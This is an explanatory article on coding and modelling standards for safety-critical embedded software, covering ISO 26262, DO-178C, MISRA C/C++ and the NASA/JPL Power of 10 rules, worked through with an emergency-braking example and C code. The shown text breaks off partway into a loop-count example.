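# Modelling and coding standards for safety-critical embedded software, and how far they cover learned and autonomous components

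## What the standards are for and where they sit in a safety project

Embedded software runs inside a device and controls it, as in an engine controller or an infusion pump, which meters a drug into a patient's vein. The processor is often small, the software has to respond within a fixed time, and usually nobody is on hand to restart it when it fails. Engineers call such software safety-critical if a malfunction could injure or kill someone.

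Engineers who build safety-critical embedded software can follow published standards. Some govern a whole project, from the first hazard analysis to the last test. Others are much narrower and govern how a programmer may write code or a designer may draw block diagrams.

A simplified example is an emergency-braking function in a car. A camera behind the windscreen delivers images, and a small neural network, whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to example images, marks the pedestrians in each one. A controller that engineers have programmed in the ordinary way uses the distance to the nearest pedestrian and the car's speed to determine when to brake. The function can do harm by failing to brake for a person, or by braking hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.

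### Integrity levels

An integrity level is a grade of required rigour, set by how bad a failure would be. The car industry uses the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes how software gets its grade. The project first carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment, which identifies hazardous events and sets a safety goal for each. Each hazard receives a grade from ASIL A, the lowest risk, to ASIL D, the highest. The safety goal and the requirements that engineers derive from it inherit that grade. A part graded QM, for "quality management", needs no safety management.

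In the braking example, one safety goal might be that the car never brakes hard without cause. The requirements on the controller inherit the grade that the analysis gives this goal, and that grade determines how much checking the controller's code needs.

Aviation also grades software by letter, but in the reverse order from cars, with A as the most severe grade instead of the mildest. Its main software document is DO-178C, issued by the American standards body RTCA. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, its predecessor, DO-178B, was the primary route to regulatory approval for software on commercial aeroplanes for about two decades. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, explain that DO-178C's levels follow from the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. Level A has the most rigorous objectives and Level E has none. Level A corresponds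 to a catastrophic failure, which Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) describes as one that could involve multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft.

### Why C needs restricting

C is the most common language for embedded systems because compilers exist for almost any processor, compiled C runs fast and without hidden overhead, and the language gives easy access to the hardware (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018, *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*). Much of that speed comes from letting the compiler map each operation directly to the processor's own operation. Where processors differ, the C standard often does not specify the result.

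For example, C does not define the result of shifting a 32-bit variable left by 32 places. If the variable holds 1, one would expect the shift to push the 1 off the end and leave 0. Intel's processors from the 286 onwards use only the lowest five bits of the shift count, so they shift by 0 places and the variable still holds 1. C does not require a result of 0 because compilers for such chips would then have to add instructions.

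Undefined behaviour is what a program does in cases where the language definition imposes no requirement. The most familiar case is signed integer overflow, where a result is too large for its type. Suppose the braking controller computes a stopping distance from the square of the speed, in centimetres per second, on a chip whose basic signed integer has 16 bits and can hold at most 32,767. At 50 km/h the speed is 1,389 and its square is 1,929,321, which does not fit. C does not define what happens then, although it requires unsigned integers, which cannot be negative, to wrap round to a smaller value.

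Besides producing wrong numbers, undefined behaviour can lead a compiler to remove checks from a program. *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, Svoboda's draft for the committee that maintains C, gives the example of `if (x + 1 > x)`, a test that programmers commonly write to guard against overflow. The condition can only be false if overflow has occurred. The compiler is allowed to assume that overflow never occurs, which makes the condition always true, so many compilers delete the test. A reviewer would still see the guard in the source code, even though it is missing from the compiled program. Svoboda adds that bugs of this kind often do not appear at the low optimisation settings programmers use during development. They can therefore pass many tests and show up only in the optimised build.

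Unspecified behaviour is milder. The C standard allows two or more possibilities, and the compiler may choose any of them each time. The usual example is the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Say the braking code contains `update(next_reading(), next_reading())`, and the programmer expects the left call to run first and fetch the distance, then the right call to fetch the speed. A correct C compiler may make the calls in either order, and if the right call runs first, the controller uses the speed as the distance.

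*MISRA*, a 2025 set of slides by Banks, chairman of the working group behind the best-known coding standard for C, counts 211 undefined and 61 unspecified cases in the language. The totals depend on the edition of the language and the method of counting. An earlier proposal to WG14, the ISO working group for C, gave 185 and 58. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026) uses a list for the C23 edition in which the undefined cases are numbered up to 221, and notes that the list is missing some cases. By August 2026, the committee had voted changes into the next edition that remove 45 undefined cases, but signed overflow and access beyond the end of an array remain undefined.

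A project that uses C therefore has to avoid its risky parts. A language subset is the part of a programming or modelling language that remains after a set of rules forbids the risky constructs. MISRA C, which began in the British motor industry, defines the most widely known subset of C.

Checking hundreds of rules manually across a large program is impractical, so projects use static analysis, which means checking code or a model with a tool, without running it. Such a tool can settle some questions outright, such as the type of a variable, which depends only on the program's text. But whether a shift count stays below 32 may depend on a value from a sensor, and no algorithm can answer questions of that sort for every possible program. The tool therefore needs a third answer besides yes and no, "don't know". Bagnara and colleagues explain that a tool that suppresses the "don't know" answers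 can miss real violations, while one that reports them as violations raises false alarms. They work for a company that sells such tools, and they consider false alarms preferable for compliance work, because people have to find by other means whatever the tool might miss. The subset also makes analysis easier, because many of the constructs that a subset bans or limits, such as backward jumps, are ones that analysis tools handle badly.

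### Process standards, coding standards and modelling standards

Code that produces no compiler or analyser warnings is not necessarily good code, and Banks lists the belief that it is among the myths about MISRA C. Banks places the coding rules inside a documented development process that meets a standard such as ISO 26262 or DO-178C. In Banks's experience, many people go straight to the rules and ignore that process.

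Three kinds of document are in play, and the third name covers two different things.

| Kind of document | What it governs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Process standard | The whole development, from hazard analysis to testing | ISO 26262 (cars), DO-178C (aircraft) |
| Coding standard | How engineers may write source code in a given language | MISRA C, CERT C |
| Modelling standard, as a language definition | What the symbols in a diagram mean | UML, SysML |
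| Modelling standard, as rules of use | How engineers may draw models in a given tool | MathWorks Advisory Board guidelines |

Many engineers model a control function before anyone writes code for it. In Simulink, a MathWorks tool, they connect blocks into a diagram, which a code generator can then translate into C. The diagram and the C code can contain different kinds of errors, so MathWorks' *Support for Standards and Guidelines* lists its modelling guidelines and MISRA C as separate documents.

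The need for the other documents comes from the process standard. In ISO 26262, the relevant part is Part 6, on software, published in its second edition as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). Clause 5.4.2 gives the criteria for choosing a modelling, design or programming language. The language should have an unambiguous and comprehensible definition and support modular, structured programs. If the team manages its safety requirements in models, the language should suit that too. C alone does not meet the first criterion. Clause 5.4.3 requires guidelines or the development environment to cover whatever the language does not sufficiently provide, and a table lists nine topics to consider. Their grades are as follows, where "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended.

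| Topics for modelling and coding guidelines | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity; language subsets; strong typing; naming conventions | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Unambiguous graphical notation; style guides | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Defensive implementation; well-trusted design principles | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Concurrency | + | + | + | + |

Language subsets get the top grade even at ASIL A. ISO says they should exclude constructs that different programmers, modellers, compilers or code generators might interpret differently, such as those with unspecified behaviour. They should also exclude constructs that experience has shown to lead easily to mistakes, such as assignments inside conditions, and constructs that could cause unhandled run-time errors. An example of defensive implementation is a braking controller that checks that the closing speed is not zero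 before dividing the distance by it to estimate the time to a collision.

"Highly recommended" is less binding than it sounds, but a project cannot ignore it. The nine topics are each labelled with a number and a letter, which makes them alternatives under ISO 26262's rules for reading its tables. The project applies an appropriate combination, should prefer the entries with the higher grade, and has to give a rationale that its selection satisfies the requirement. A team that writes ASIL D software in unrestricted C would need to argue in writing that something else achieves what a language subset would, and it is hard to see what that argument would be.

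MISRA C appears in clause 5.4.3 only as an example, and examples in ISO 26262 are not requirements, so strictly the clause does not oblige anyone to use MISRA C. A team may choose another coding standard or modify an existing one for its product. When code is generated from a model, guidelines can apply to the model as well as to the generated C, and style guides for commercial modelling tools are acceptable candidates. Checking comes later in the process, and Banks points out that Part 6 lists static analysis among the methods for verifying single software units and again for verifying the integrated software.

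ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 in November 2024. A page titled *ISO 26262* by LDRA, which makes analysis tools, says a third edition is under development but gives no release date.

DO-178C similarly requires source code to follow a coding standard that the team can check it against, but does not prescribe a particular one. Mobility Engineering calls MISRA C and MISRA C++ the most popular choices. A supplement, DO-331, covers model-based development. Bagnara and colleagues find that standards for railways and industrial equipment, and American guidance on medical-device software, also call for language subsets.

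### Programmed, learned and autonomous components

Rules about source code assume that the source code determines what the software does. For the pedestrian detector that is only partly true.

A programmed component is software whose behaviour is set by instructions. Salay and colleagues count it as programmed whether a person or a code generator wrote the instructions, and by the same reasoning code from an AI assistant is programmed too. A learned component is software whose behaviour is set mainly by parameters fitted to data. An autonomous component chooses or carries out actions without a person directing each one, and it may be programmed, learned or both. The braking controller is programmed, and it is autonomous because it applies the brakes without asking the driver. The detector is learned, but it is not autonomous by itself because it marks pedestrians without acting on what it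 finds.

The detector is learned rather than programmed because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and colleagues argue that people recognise such categories partly from examples, and that rules capture them only in part. A rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall would remove some false detections, but no list of such rules would be a complete specification.

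Nondeterminism and opacity cause most of the difficulty with learned components. Nondeterminism means that the same starting point can lead to different results, and in a neural network it comes mainly from training. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different network even from an unchanged training set, and that two such networks may behave alike but differ widely inside, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment after retraining. Once its parameters are fixed, a network gives the same output for the same image as long as the software does the arithmetic the same way each time. Opacity means that a person cannot tell from the parameters why the network gives the output it does. An engineer can read the controller's code and see why it brakes at a certain distance, but the detector has thousands or millions of parameters, none of which stands for a coat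 or a leg. An assessor therefore has less reason to be confident that the detector works as intended.

Even the detector contains some ordinary code. Its inference code multiplies the parameters by the pixel values and adds up the results. This code can overflow an integer or run past the end of an array like any other C program.

| Part of the braking function | Kind of component | Standards that could apply |
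|---|---|---|
| Controller | Programmed | MathWorks guidelines for the model, if there is one; MISRA C for the code |
| Inference code of the detector | Programmed | MISRA C |
| Trained parameters of the detector | Learned | No coding standard; newer standards written for machine learning |
| Structure of the whole function | Programmed and learned | UML or SysML as the language for describing it |

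ISO 26262 applies to the function as a whole, but how far it covers the detector is uncertain. Salay and colleagues, working from the first edition, found that some of its software techniques make sense only for code. The 2018 edition is also limited to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. It leaves out nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. If the inference code has no faults and the parameters are exactly those that training produced, but the network still overlooks a man in a dark coat at dusk, one engineer could call that a malfunction because the function failed to do what its designers intended. Another could answer that every part worked as built and the detector is not good enough, which would put the hazard outside ISO 26262.

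## Writing C and C++ to MISRA

In the mid-1990s Ford and Land Rover were each writing rules for C code in cars. Both belonged to MISRA, a British group that had published general guidelines for vehicle software in 1994. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, the two companies agreed that a shared publication would help the industry more, and the first edition of MISRA C came out in 1998. Developers of trains, aircraft and medical devices also adopted it. LDRA's *The MISRA Language Guidelines, MISRA C:2025, and MISRA C++:2023* explains that the name no longer stands for "Motor Industry Software Reliability Association" because the full name had become misleading.

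A project that adopts MISRA C today needs two documents. MISRA C:2025 is the current edition of the coding standard and contains 223 guidelines. MISRA Compliance:2020 (MISRA, 2020) sets out what a project must do before it can claim compliance with them.

### Rules, directives and categories

Every guideline is either a rule or a directive. For a rule, the source code alone determines whether a program complies. Rule 12.2 requires shift counts to be less than the width of the variable, which prevents the undefined 32-place shift. Rule 13.2 requires an expression to give the same result in every order of evaluation that C permits, so it forbids `update(next_reading(), next_reading())` if each call fetches a new reading.

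Checking compliance with a directive requires information beyond the source code. Directive 3.1, for example, requires all code to be traceable to documented requirements, so a checker needs those documents too. Directives can also leave room for judgement, so two analysis tools may report different violations in the same code.

Each guideline also has a category, which determines what happens when code breaks it:

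- Mandatory: the project may never break the guideline.
- Required: the project may break it only with a deviation, which is a documented and approved breach.
- Advisory: the project should follow it as far as is reasonably practical. The team has to identify violations but does not have to justify each one formally.
- Disapplied: nobody needs to check it.

The categories do not rank the guidelines by importance. Rule 1.3, which bans undefined behaviour in general, is required rather than mandatory. So is Rule 1.1, under which a program must be valid C, although Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2021) call it one of the cornerstones of MISRA C in *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines*.

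### Decidability and scope

MISRA C marks each rule as decidable or undecidable. A rule is decidable if a correctly configured tool can always determine whether code complies, as with Rule 16.4, which requires a default label in every `switch` statement. Rules are usually undecidable if they depend on run-time values, as the rule on shift counts does, or on whether execution reaches a certain point.

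Rule 9.1 forbids reading a local variable before the program has set it. Suppose a function declares `gap_m` without a value, calls `read_gap(&gap_m)` and then uses `gap_m`. Whether `gap_m` has a value by then depends on `read_gap`, which may be defined in another file and may set the variable on some runs but not others.

LDRA describes undecidable rules as ones that always need manual review. MISRA says, however, that a tool can often settle individual cases and that programmers can write code that makes this easier. For example, if `gap_m` receives a value in its declaration, there is no doubt that it has been initialised. MISRA also warns that code does not necessarily comply just because a tool reports nothing.

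The scope of a rule is either a single translation unit (one source file and the headers it includes) or the whole system. A checker can find a missing default label in one file, but it must analyse the entire program to confirm that a global variable has exactly one definition. Banks assigns single-unit rules to the unit verification stage of ISO 26262 and system-wide rules to the integration stage. A team that only runs its checker on one file at a time has therefore not fully checked the system-wide rules.

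### From 127 guidelines to 223

Banks gives these counts, which leave out deleted guidelines:

| Edition | Versions of C | Directives | Rules | Total | Mandatory | Required | Advisory | Disapplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | C90 | – | 127 | 127 | – | 94 | 33 | – |
| 2004 | C90 | – | 142 | 142 | – | 121 | 21 | – |
| 2012 | C90, C99 | 16 | 143 | 159 | 10 | 110 | 39 | – |
| 2023 | C90 to C18 | 21 | 200 | 221 | 23 | 151 | 47 | – |
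| 2025 | C90 to C18 | 22 | 201 | 223 | 22 | 153 | 47 | 1 |

According to MISRA, the 2004 edition split complex rules so that each dealt with one issue, and it removed the option of working without a tool. The 2012 edition added directives, the mandatory category and the decidability marks. Much of the later growth came from 14 security guidelines added in 2016 and guidelines on multithreading added in 2023.

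The 2025 edition is a smaller revision. LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025) counts 79 changes, of which only 12 of the modifications to existing guidelines affect what compliant code has to do. There are four new rules:

- Rule 8.18 bans "tentative definitions" in header files. These are variable declarations with neither an initial value nor the word `extern`, and they can create the same variable several times.
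- Rule 8.19 discourages `extern` declarations in source files, because they hide dependencies between files.
- Rule 11.11 bans `if (ptr)` as a test of a pointer. The programmer has to write out the comparison with `NULL`.
- Rule 19.3 concerns unions, whose members share the same memory. A program may not read a member that it has not set.

MISRA also deleted two guidelines, moving their content into others, and changed the rule on compiler extensions to a directive. Perforce, which sells a checking tool, notes that MISRA will not reuse the deleted numbers for new guidelines, so old reports remain readable.

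The most debated change is that MISRA has disapplied Rule 15.5, under which a function should have a single exit at its end. According to MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 Rule 15.5*, the rule exists because an early return can accidentally skip later code and makes it harder to see which arguments the function has modified. The toolmaker Parasoft traces the rule to assembly programming, where a jump could go anywhere, whereas in C every return leads back to the caller. Qt's *MISRA C:2025* points out that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, still encourage a comparable practice, so a car project may have to reinstate the rule. Teams should also check how their tool treats the rule, since SciTools' *MISRA C 2025*, the rule list for one such tool, still shows it as advisory.

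### A worked example

The following function could belong to the emergency-braking controller. It calculates the car's stopping distance and returns true if the nearest pedestrian is within that distance. `read_gap` fetches the distance to the pedestrian from the detector, or returns false and leaves its argument unchanged if there is no valid reading.

```c
bool must_brake(uint32_t speed_cms, road_t road)
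{
    uint16_t gap_m;      /* distance to the pedestrian, m   */
    uint32_t decel;      /* braking the road allows, cm/s^2 */
    uint8_t  stop_m;     /* stopping distance, m            */

    read_gap(&gap_m);
    switch (road)
    {
        case ROAD_DRY:
            decel = 800U;
        default:         /* ice, or unknown */
            decel = 100U;
            break;
    }
    stop_m = (speed_cms * speed_cms) / (200U * decel);
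    return gap_m <= stop_m;
}
```

This is legal C and it compiles, but it contains four faults.

The code discards the result of the call to `read_gap`. Rule 17.7 requires a program to use the value a function returns, and Directive 4.7 requires it to test error information. MISRA classes both guidelines as "required".

The code does not test the result, so the last line may read `gap_m` before anything has set it. This breaks Rule 9.1, a mandatory rule, and the behaviour is undefined. Typically the program uses whatever number an earlier calculation left in that memory. The car brakes hard on an empty road if that number is 3 and does not brake at all if it is 5,000.

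The dry-road case has no `break`, so execution continues into the next case and overwrites 800 with 100, the value for ice. Under Rule 16.3, which is in the required category, each clause must end with a `break`. At 50 km/h the calculated stopping distance on a dry road becomes 96 metres instead of 12, so the car brakes for someone nearly 100 metres away.

Finally, `stop_m` has eight bits and holds at most 255. Rule 10.3, also required, forbids assigning a value to a narrower type. At 90 km/h on ice the stopping distance is 312 metres, but C keeps only the lowest eight bits, so `stop_m` becomes 56. With a pedestrian 100 metres ahead, the function returns false and the car does not brake. Below about 80 km/h the distance always fits, so tests at town speeds would not reveal the fault.

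A corrected version looks like this:

```c
bool must_brake(uint32_t speed_cms, road_t road)
{
    bool     brake = false;
    uint16_t gap_m = 0U;
    uint32_t decel;
    uint32_t stop_m;

    switch (road)
    {
        case ROAD_DRY:
            decel = 800U;
            break;
        default:         /* ice, or unknown */
            decel = 100U;
            break;
    }
    stop_m = (speed_cms * speed_cms) / (200U * decel);

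    if (read_gap(&gap_m))
    {
        brake = (gap_m <= stop_m);
    }
    else
    {
        report_fault();
    }
    return brake;
}
```

The guidelines require the programmer to test for a missing reading but do not specify what the car should do about one. The car may hit a pedestrian if the function returns false, or brake hard in front of a lorry if it returns true. This version reports a fault and does not brake. Whether that is the right choice depends on the hazard analysis.

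### Claiming compliance

MISRA does not certify tools or code, according to Phaedrus Systems, a British supplier of embedded-software tools. Each project claims compliance itself, and its customer decides whether the evidence is good enough. MISRA has made the 2020 compliance document a mandatory reference for the 2023 and later editions. Under that document, only a project can be compliant, not a whole company.

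At the start of the work, the customer and the supplier agree on a "guideline re-categorization plan". The plan can make a required guideline mandatory, or an advisory one required or mandatory. The only relaxation it allows is to disapply an advisory guideline, with a written reason. MISRA has found that compelling reasons to deviate arise for only a few of the required guidelines, so a project can make many of the others mandatory. Banks lists a ready-made plan for automatically generated code, and another, still in progress in 2025, for the ASILs of ISO 26262.

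The next step is an enforcement plan, which lists the compiler message, analysis tool or manual procedure that will detect violations of each guideline. SciTools lists 207 of the 223 guidelines as supported by its checker. The other 16, including the directives on data races and deadlocks between threads, have to be covered by other means.

The plan also has to record each tool's version and settings, with evidence that the tool detects what the project relies on it to detect. Settings matter because, for instance, the analyser's integer width must match the compiler's. If the controller's chip has 16-bit integers and the analyser is set to 32, it can miss real overflows. For evidence, MISRA suggests a set of small test files, each containing one known violation. Running these tests would also show buyers whether a particular tool has large gaps in its coverage. On MISRA's forum, dg1980 (2017),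 in *Tool certification process*, complained that customers very often discover such gaps only after they have bought the tool, though this is one anonymous user's experience.

Programmers should then check code as they write it, before review and unit testing. A message from a tool doesn't always mean that the code is wrong, because the tool may have found only a possible violation or made a mistake. It may also have found a real problem that no guideline covers. If the team leaves the code as it is, it has to record why, and a qualified person has to approve the record.

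#### Deviations

When code actually breaks a required guideline, the team should normally correct the code. A deviation needs one of four reasons: better overall code quality, access to hardware, difficulty integrating outside code, or outside code that was not written to MISRA's guidelines. The programmer's convenience does not justify a deviation, and no deviation is justified if a reasonable alternative would avoid the violation.

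The compliance document contains a sample deviation record for an imaginary vehicle project. The code multiplies two 16-bit numbers and stores the result in 32 bits. Rule 10.6 forbids this because a reader cannot easily tell which width the arithmetic uses. Converting both numbers to 32 bits first would satisfy the rule, but the project's compiler would then call a library routine that takes up to 100 clock cycles instead of using a single-cycle instruction. The software would miss a 10-microsecond deadline, putting the vehicle's emissions target and more than $10 million at risk.

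The record explains why a faster clock, another processor, another compiler and a rewritten library routine are each impractical. It limits the deviation to one type of calculation, which goes in a macro with a comment that suppresses the tool's warning. The software team leader signs the record and the engineering director approves it.

Despite that care, the risk assessment is wrong. It lists no consequences, on the grounds that both versions of the code always give the same result, but they do so only when the product fits in a signed 32-bit integer. The compiler's `int` has 32 bits, so C converts each 16-bit number to a signed `int` before multiplying. If both numbers are 50,000, the product is 2,500,000,000, which overflows the signed `int` and causes undefined behaviour. In the version that complies with Rule 10.6, the numbers are unsigned and the product fits. A reviewer should have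 asked for upper limits on the two inputs, and the record gives none.

Many deviations follow familiar patterns, so a project can prepare deviation permits. A permit describes a use case in which a violation may be justified and the conditions that apply, and individual deviation records can refer to it. MISRA publishes some permits, and customers and suppliers can write their own. Permits save experienced engineers a lot of time, but an error in one carries over to every deviation that relies on it. MISRA's sample permit for Rule 10.6 contains the same mistaken claim about identical results.

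The customer can also use permits to control deviations. In one arrangement MISRA describes, the supplier writes its own deviations and the customer reviews them at milestones, which risks late arguments and rework. In another, the contract makes most guidelines mandatory and allows deviations from the rest only under permits agreed in advance. This takes more preparation, and work may stop while the customer considers a new permit.

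#### Code from outside the project

Most projects use some code from outside the current project, which MISRA calls "adopted code". Examples include device drivers, operating systems, mathematical libraries, automatically generated code and code from earlier products. The compiler's standard library does not have to comply, although calls to it do.

Adopted code can have its own, less strict reclassification plan, since it already contains violations and the team often cannot change it. The team still has to review these violations and cover any violations of required guidelines with deviations. Code that violates a guideline MISRA made mandatory cannot count as compliant. MISRA also says that compliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for adopted code to be good quality, so the project has to assess the code's safety separately.

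Some violations also appear only when separate pieces of code are combined. Suppose a supplier's compliant header defines the macro `NOT_NULL(a)` as `((a) != 0)`. If the project's programmers apply the macro to a pointer, the expanded code compares that pointer with 0, where Rule 11.9 allows only `NULL`. The violation appears in the project's file, although the supplier's macro caused it.

Analysis tools complicate this further. SEGGER's *MISRA-C:2012 compliance* explains that the company, which sells the real-time operating system embOS, documents and justifies its violations, including those of advisory guidelines. Comments in the source code suppress the corresponding warnings, but only in one analyser. A customer who uses a different analyser will see the warnings and has to match them to SEGGER's document.

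#### The compliance summary

At the end, the supplier produces a compliance summary with an entry for every guideline. Each guideline's original MISRA category limits what its entry may contain.

| Category in MISRA C | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Compliant |
| Required | Compliant; deviations |
| Advisory | Compliant; deviations; violations; disapplied |

Each entry in the summary reflects the worst case in the whole project. If only a purchased driver deviates from a rule, the entry for that rule is "deviations". "MISRA compliant" can therefore describe a project with no violations or one with hundreds of approved deviations, and a customer needs the summary and the deviation records to tell the two apart.

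### Satisfying the checker instead of the rule

In Banks's experience, managers often use static analysis to tick boxes, and programmers often just try to avoid its warnings. Many people find the MISRA rules picky, and Banks suspects this is because they rely on the tool and never read the book, which gives a rationale for each guideline.

The braking function shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a programmer adds the missing `break` and then makes three quick changes to the faulty version:

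```c
uint16_t gap_m = 0U;
(void)read_gap(&gap_m);
stop_m = (uint8_t)((speed_cms * speed_cms) / (200U * decel));
```

The variable now has an initial value, which satisfies Rule 9.1. The `(void)` cast marks the unused result as deliberate, which Rule 17.7 accepts, and the `(uint8_t)` cast makes the narrowing explicit, which satisfies Rule 10.3. But 312 metres still turns into 56, and whenever the detector has no valid reading, the distance is now 0, so the car brakes as hard as if it were touching a pedestrian. The code still breaks Directive 4.7, but a tool may miss this if it can't distinguish an error code from any other return value.

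Bagnara and colleagues stress that MISRA C is preventive. A bug-finding tool reports code that is likely to be wrong, whereas many MISRA rules ban a construct because it often leads to mistakes, even if a particular use is harmless. A programmer who expects bug reports will regard warnings about harmless uses as false alarms. To make the reasons clearer, they sort the guidelines of the 2012 edition into 16 groups by rationale. One group of 41 guidelines, which includes Rule 9.1, covers misuse of the language, the compiler or the library that may leave the program with no defined meaning, and a team that knows this will be slower to ask for a deviation.

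MISRA notes that the protection from one guideline may depend on another, so a deviation that looks harmless by itself can undermine a rule the team believes it is following.

Late adoption is another common problem. Banks describes making finished code compliant as time-consuming and frustrating, and the changes may introduce defects or require recertification. MISRA accepts that the risk of rewriting code with a good service record may outweigh the benefit.

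### MISRA C++

MISRA published its first guidelines for C++ in 2008, for the 2003 version of the language. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers that develops shared software platforms, later needed rules for C++14, the 2014 version. According to Embedded Computing Design's *The AUTOSAR C++ and MISRA C++ Integration and Adaptive Development*, AUTOSAR extended the 2008 rules itself, unaware that MISRA had already committed to updating them, and the industry ended up with two overlapping sets.

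In January 2019 AUTOSAR and MISRA announced that they would merge their C++ guidelines. The result, MISRA C++:2023, appeared in October 2023 and covers C++17. It uses the same categories and compliance process as MISRA C. Perforce's list of its rules includes a required rule against global variables and a mandatory rule against returning a pointer to a local variable, which ceases to exist when the function ends.

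According to All About Industries' *Safety-critical software*, AUTOSAR gave recommendations on design, tools and documentation as well as implementation, while MISRA deals only with implementation. A team that moves from the AUTOSAR rules to the merged document, MISRA C++:2023, may need to keep the guidance on design, tools and documentation somewhere else.

In 2026 MISRA issued a corrigendum, and the current edition is now MISRA C++:2023 (TC1:2026). MISRA says that it adds no guidelines and is equivalent to the 2023 text. It can still change what a tool reports. Camacho (2026), in *MISRA C++:2023 TC1:2026*, describes several cases for Parasoft:

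- Programmers often write `assert(false && "Unexpected case")` in a branch that should never run. The condition is always false, and Rule 0.0.2 now has an exception for it.
- Rule 6.4.2 had unintentionally ruled out a common design in which a class passes itself as a parameter to its own base class. The corrigendum allows it under certain conditions.
- Rule 28.6.3 restricts the use of an object after the program has moved its contents elsewhere. The new text recognises that some standard pointer types remain in a well-defined state.
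- Rule 0.2.3 used to have single-unit scope and now needs analysis of the whole system. Rule 21.6.4 has changed in the opposite direction.

Qt's *MISRA C++:2023 (TC1:2026) Supported From Day One* adds that MISRA replaced the word "assignment" in more than a dozen rules, because the C++ standard uses it in a different sense. Violations may therefore appear or disappear in unchanged code when a project updates its checker mid-development. The enforcement plan should state which version of the MISRA text the checker follows.

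### BARR-C and Rust

BARR-C:2018, a coding standard for embedded C from the American consultancy Barr Group, bans fewer constructs than MISRA C but also prescribes layout and naming, which MISRA leaves to each organisation. Bagnara and colleagues list it among the standards that MISRA C influenced. A project can use the two together, because MISRA's compliance document calls for a style guide but doesn't supply one. A team with no obligation to follow MISRA can start with BARR-C alone, but it can't claim MISRA compliance on that basis.

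Some projects avoid C's problems by choosing another language. Banks lists an addendum on Rust among the documents comparing MISRA C with other languages and standards, but MISRA has not turned it into a coding standard for Rust. In the braking function, Rust's compiler would reject the read of an unset variable and the silent narrowing to eight bits, and Rust's counterpart of `switch` does not fall through to the next case. An explicit conversion with `as u8` would still turn 312 into 56.

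## Writing flight software to the NASA and JPL rules

By 2006 many coding standards had a hundred rules or more. *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) argued that such long lists have little effect on how programmers write code, mainly because tools cannot check many of the rules. Holzmann, who led the Laboratory for Reliable Software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), proposed a limit of ten rules, few enough to remember and strict enough for a tool to check.

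JPL later wrote a longer standard based on the ten rules. NASA's requirements take precedence over both and let each project choose its coding rules.

### The ten rules

The rules are for C, and most of them exist to make a program easier to analyse.

1. Use only simple control flow, without `goto`, recursion, or the functions `setjmp` and `longjmp`, which jump from one function into another. Recursion means that a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Without it, a tool can calculate the most stack memory a program will ever need.
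2. Give every loop a fixed upper limit that a tool can prove. The tool can then calculate the largest number of times each statement runs. For a loop that should run for ever, such as a task scheduler, the tool must be able to prove that it never ends.
3. Do not allocate memory dynamically after start-up. C's `malloc` can take an unpredictable time, and programmers forget to release memory or keep using it after releasing it. If all memory is fixed and the stack has a known limit, a tool can prove that the program never runs out.
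4. Keep each function to one printed page, or about 60 lines, so that a reviewer can understand and verify it as a unit.
5. Write an average of at least two assertions per function. An assertion tests for something that should never happen, and if it fails, the program must take a recovery action such as returning an error. An assertion that a tool can prove will never fail breaks the rule, so nobody can fill the quota with `assert(true)`.
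6. Declare data at the smallest possible scope. Other code cannot corrupt a variable it cannot reach, and an engineer tracing a wrong value has fewer statements to search.
7. Check the result of every function that returns one, and check every parameter a function receives. Errors then travel up the chain of calls instead of disappearing.
8. Use the preprocessor, which rewrites the source text before compilation, only to include header files and define simple macros. Complicated macros confuse analysis tools. Conditional compilation, which includes or omits code depending on a setting, also multiplies the testing: ten such settings can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the program.
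9. Follow no more than one pointer at a time, and do not use function pointers. With a function pointer, the program chooses at run time which function to call, so a tool may be unable to prove that there is no recursion.
10. Compile with every warning switched on from the first day, run at least one static analyser daily, and allow no warnings from either.

Under Holzmann's Rule 2, a loop is a violation if the tool cannot prove that its number of iterations is limited, even if it always ends in practice. The programmer has to rewrite the loop until the proof is easy. For undecidable questions, MISRA instead leaves the team to settle the cases that a tool cannot.

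### Calculating a stack limit

Each function call places a frame on the stack, an area of memory that holds the function's local variables and the address to return to. The frame disappears when the function returns. Suppose the functions in the emergency-braking controller have these frames:

| Function | Frame (bytes) | Functions it calls |
|---|---|---|
| `control_task` | 64 | `must_brake` |
| `must_brake` | 32 | `read_gap`, `report_fault` |
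| `read_gap` | 48 | `bus_read` |
| `bus_read` | 40 | `checksum` |
| `checksum` | 16 | none |
| `report_fault` | 24 | `log_write` |
| `log_write` | 160 | none |

These calls can follow two paths. The one through `read_gap` needs 64 + 32 + 48 + 40 + 16 = 200 bytes. The one through `report_fault` has fewer calls but needs 64 + 32 + 24 + 160 = 280 bytes, so the task needs at most 280 bytes. Tests with a working detector would never use more than 200. If the engineers reserve 512 bytes, the task fits, leaving 232 bytes for anything else that uses the same stack, such as interrupts.

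If a programmer makes `log_write` call `report_fault` whenever the log is full, the two functions call each other, and each extra round adds 184 bytes. The second round brings the total to 464 bytes and the third to 648, which overflows the stack. A tool can no longer calculate a limit because the number of rounds depends on how long the log stays full.

### Calculating a loop count

Suppose the detector now reports several pedestrians in a linked list, in which each entry points to the next. The function below finds the nearest one. The macro `c_assert` returns true if its condition holds, and otherwise logs the failure and returns false.

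```c
#define MAX_OBJECTS 32U

bool nearest_gap(const object_t *head, uint16_t *gap_m)
{
    const object_t *p = head;
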